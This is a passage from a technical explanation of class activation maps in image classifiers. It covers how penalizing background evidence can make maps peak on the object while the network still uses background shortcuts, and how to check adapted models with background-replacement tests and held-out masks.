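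The best reply is that, in a network with average pooling and one linear layer, the raw class activation map is an exact breakdown of the logit. If training reduces the sand's cells to zero in the raw camel map, those cells stop contributing to the camel logit. Training the map therefore trains the model, and the trained map still shows each cell's contribution correctly.

This reply is right about the cells but not about the pixels beneath them. In the cow photograph, the sand's cells added 5 to "camel", the sky's cells 3 and the cow's body 1, for a logit of 9. If we retrain the classifier with a penalty on any evidence outside the animal, the network could learn to use the animal instead. But the cells over the cow also depend on the pixels around it, so the network could carry the information about the sand and sky into those cells. They would then contribute the entire logit of 9. The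 prediction would still be "camel", but the map would peak on the cow.

The penalty is equally low whether the network has stopped using the sand or still uses it without the map showing it. We can distinguish these cases by replacing the sand. If the lead of "camel" falls by 5 when the sand disappears, even though the map gives the sand no weight, the network still uses the shortcut. Before training, a map highlighting the cow would have been weak evidence that the classifier used the cow. It is even weaker evidence after training, because the loss has rewarded any change that produces such a map, whether or not the classifier uses the cow.

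Checking with a different heatmap method only partly solves the problem. HiResCAM would give the same result as Grad-CAM in this network, and any method that works with the final grid has the same limitation. Tests that remove pixels are more independent, but their scores are hard to compare between models because training can change how a network responds to damaged images.

The most convincing evidence in these studies comes from measurements that don't use maps. Medina and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, which directly tests whether the model still classifies images correctly when the background no longer matches the label. They also compared the label network's internal features for birds on land and on water. The distance between the two groups was 20 for eX2L and 128 for GroupDRO, which suggests that eX2L's features contain less information about the background.

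### Checking an adapted model

Anyone adapting a model should keep the source version, because comparing its maps with the adapted model's on the same target images avoids most of the problems of comparing different datasets. Both sets of maps should explain the same class and use the same color scale. As in tests with corrupted images, it helps to separate the images whose prediction changed from those whose prediction stayed the same, because the maps of the unchanged group can shift without affecting accuracy.

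Replacing the object and then the background in a few dozen images from each group shows which one each version of the model depends on. This requires a rough outline of the object but no class labels. If the adapted model depends more on the background than the source model did, its pseudo-labels may have reinforced a shortcut, even if its accuracy has gone up.

A small set of masks is probably more useful if it is held back until adaptation has finished. With only ten annotated images, a pointing-game hit rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points, so choosing a checkpoint by that score could select a bad one by chance. Images used to choose a checkpoint also can't give a fair estimate of how good its maps are.
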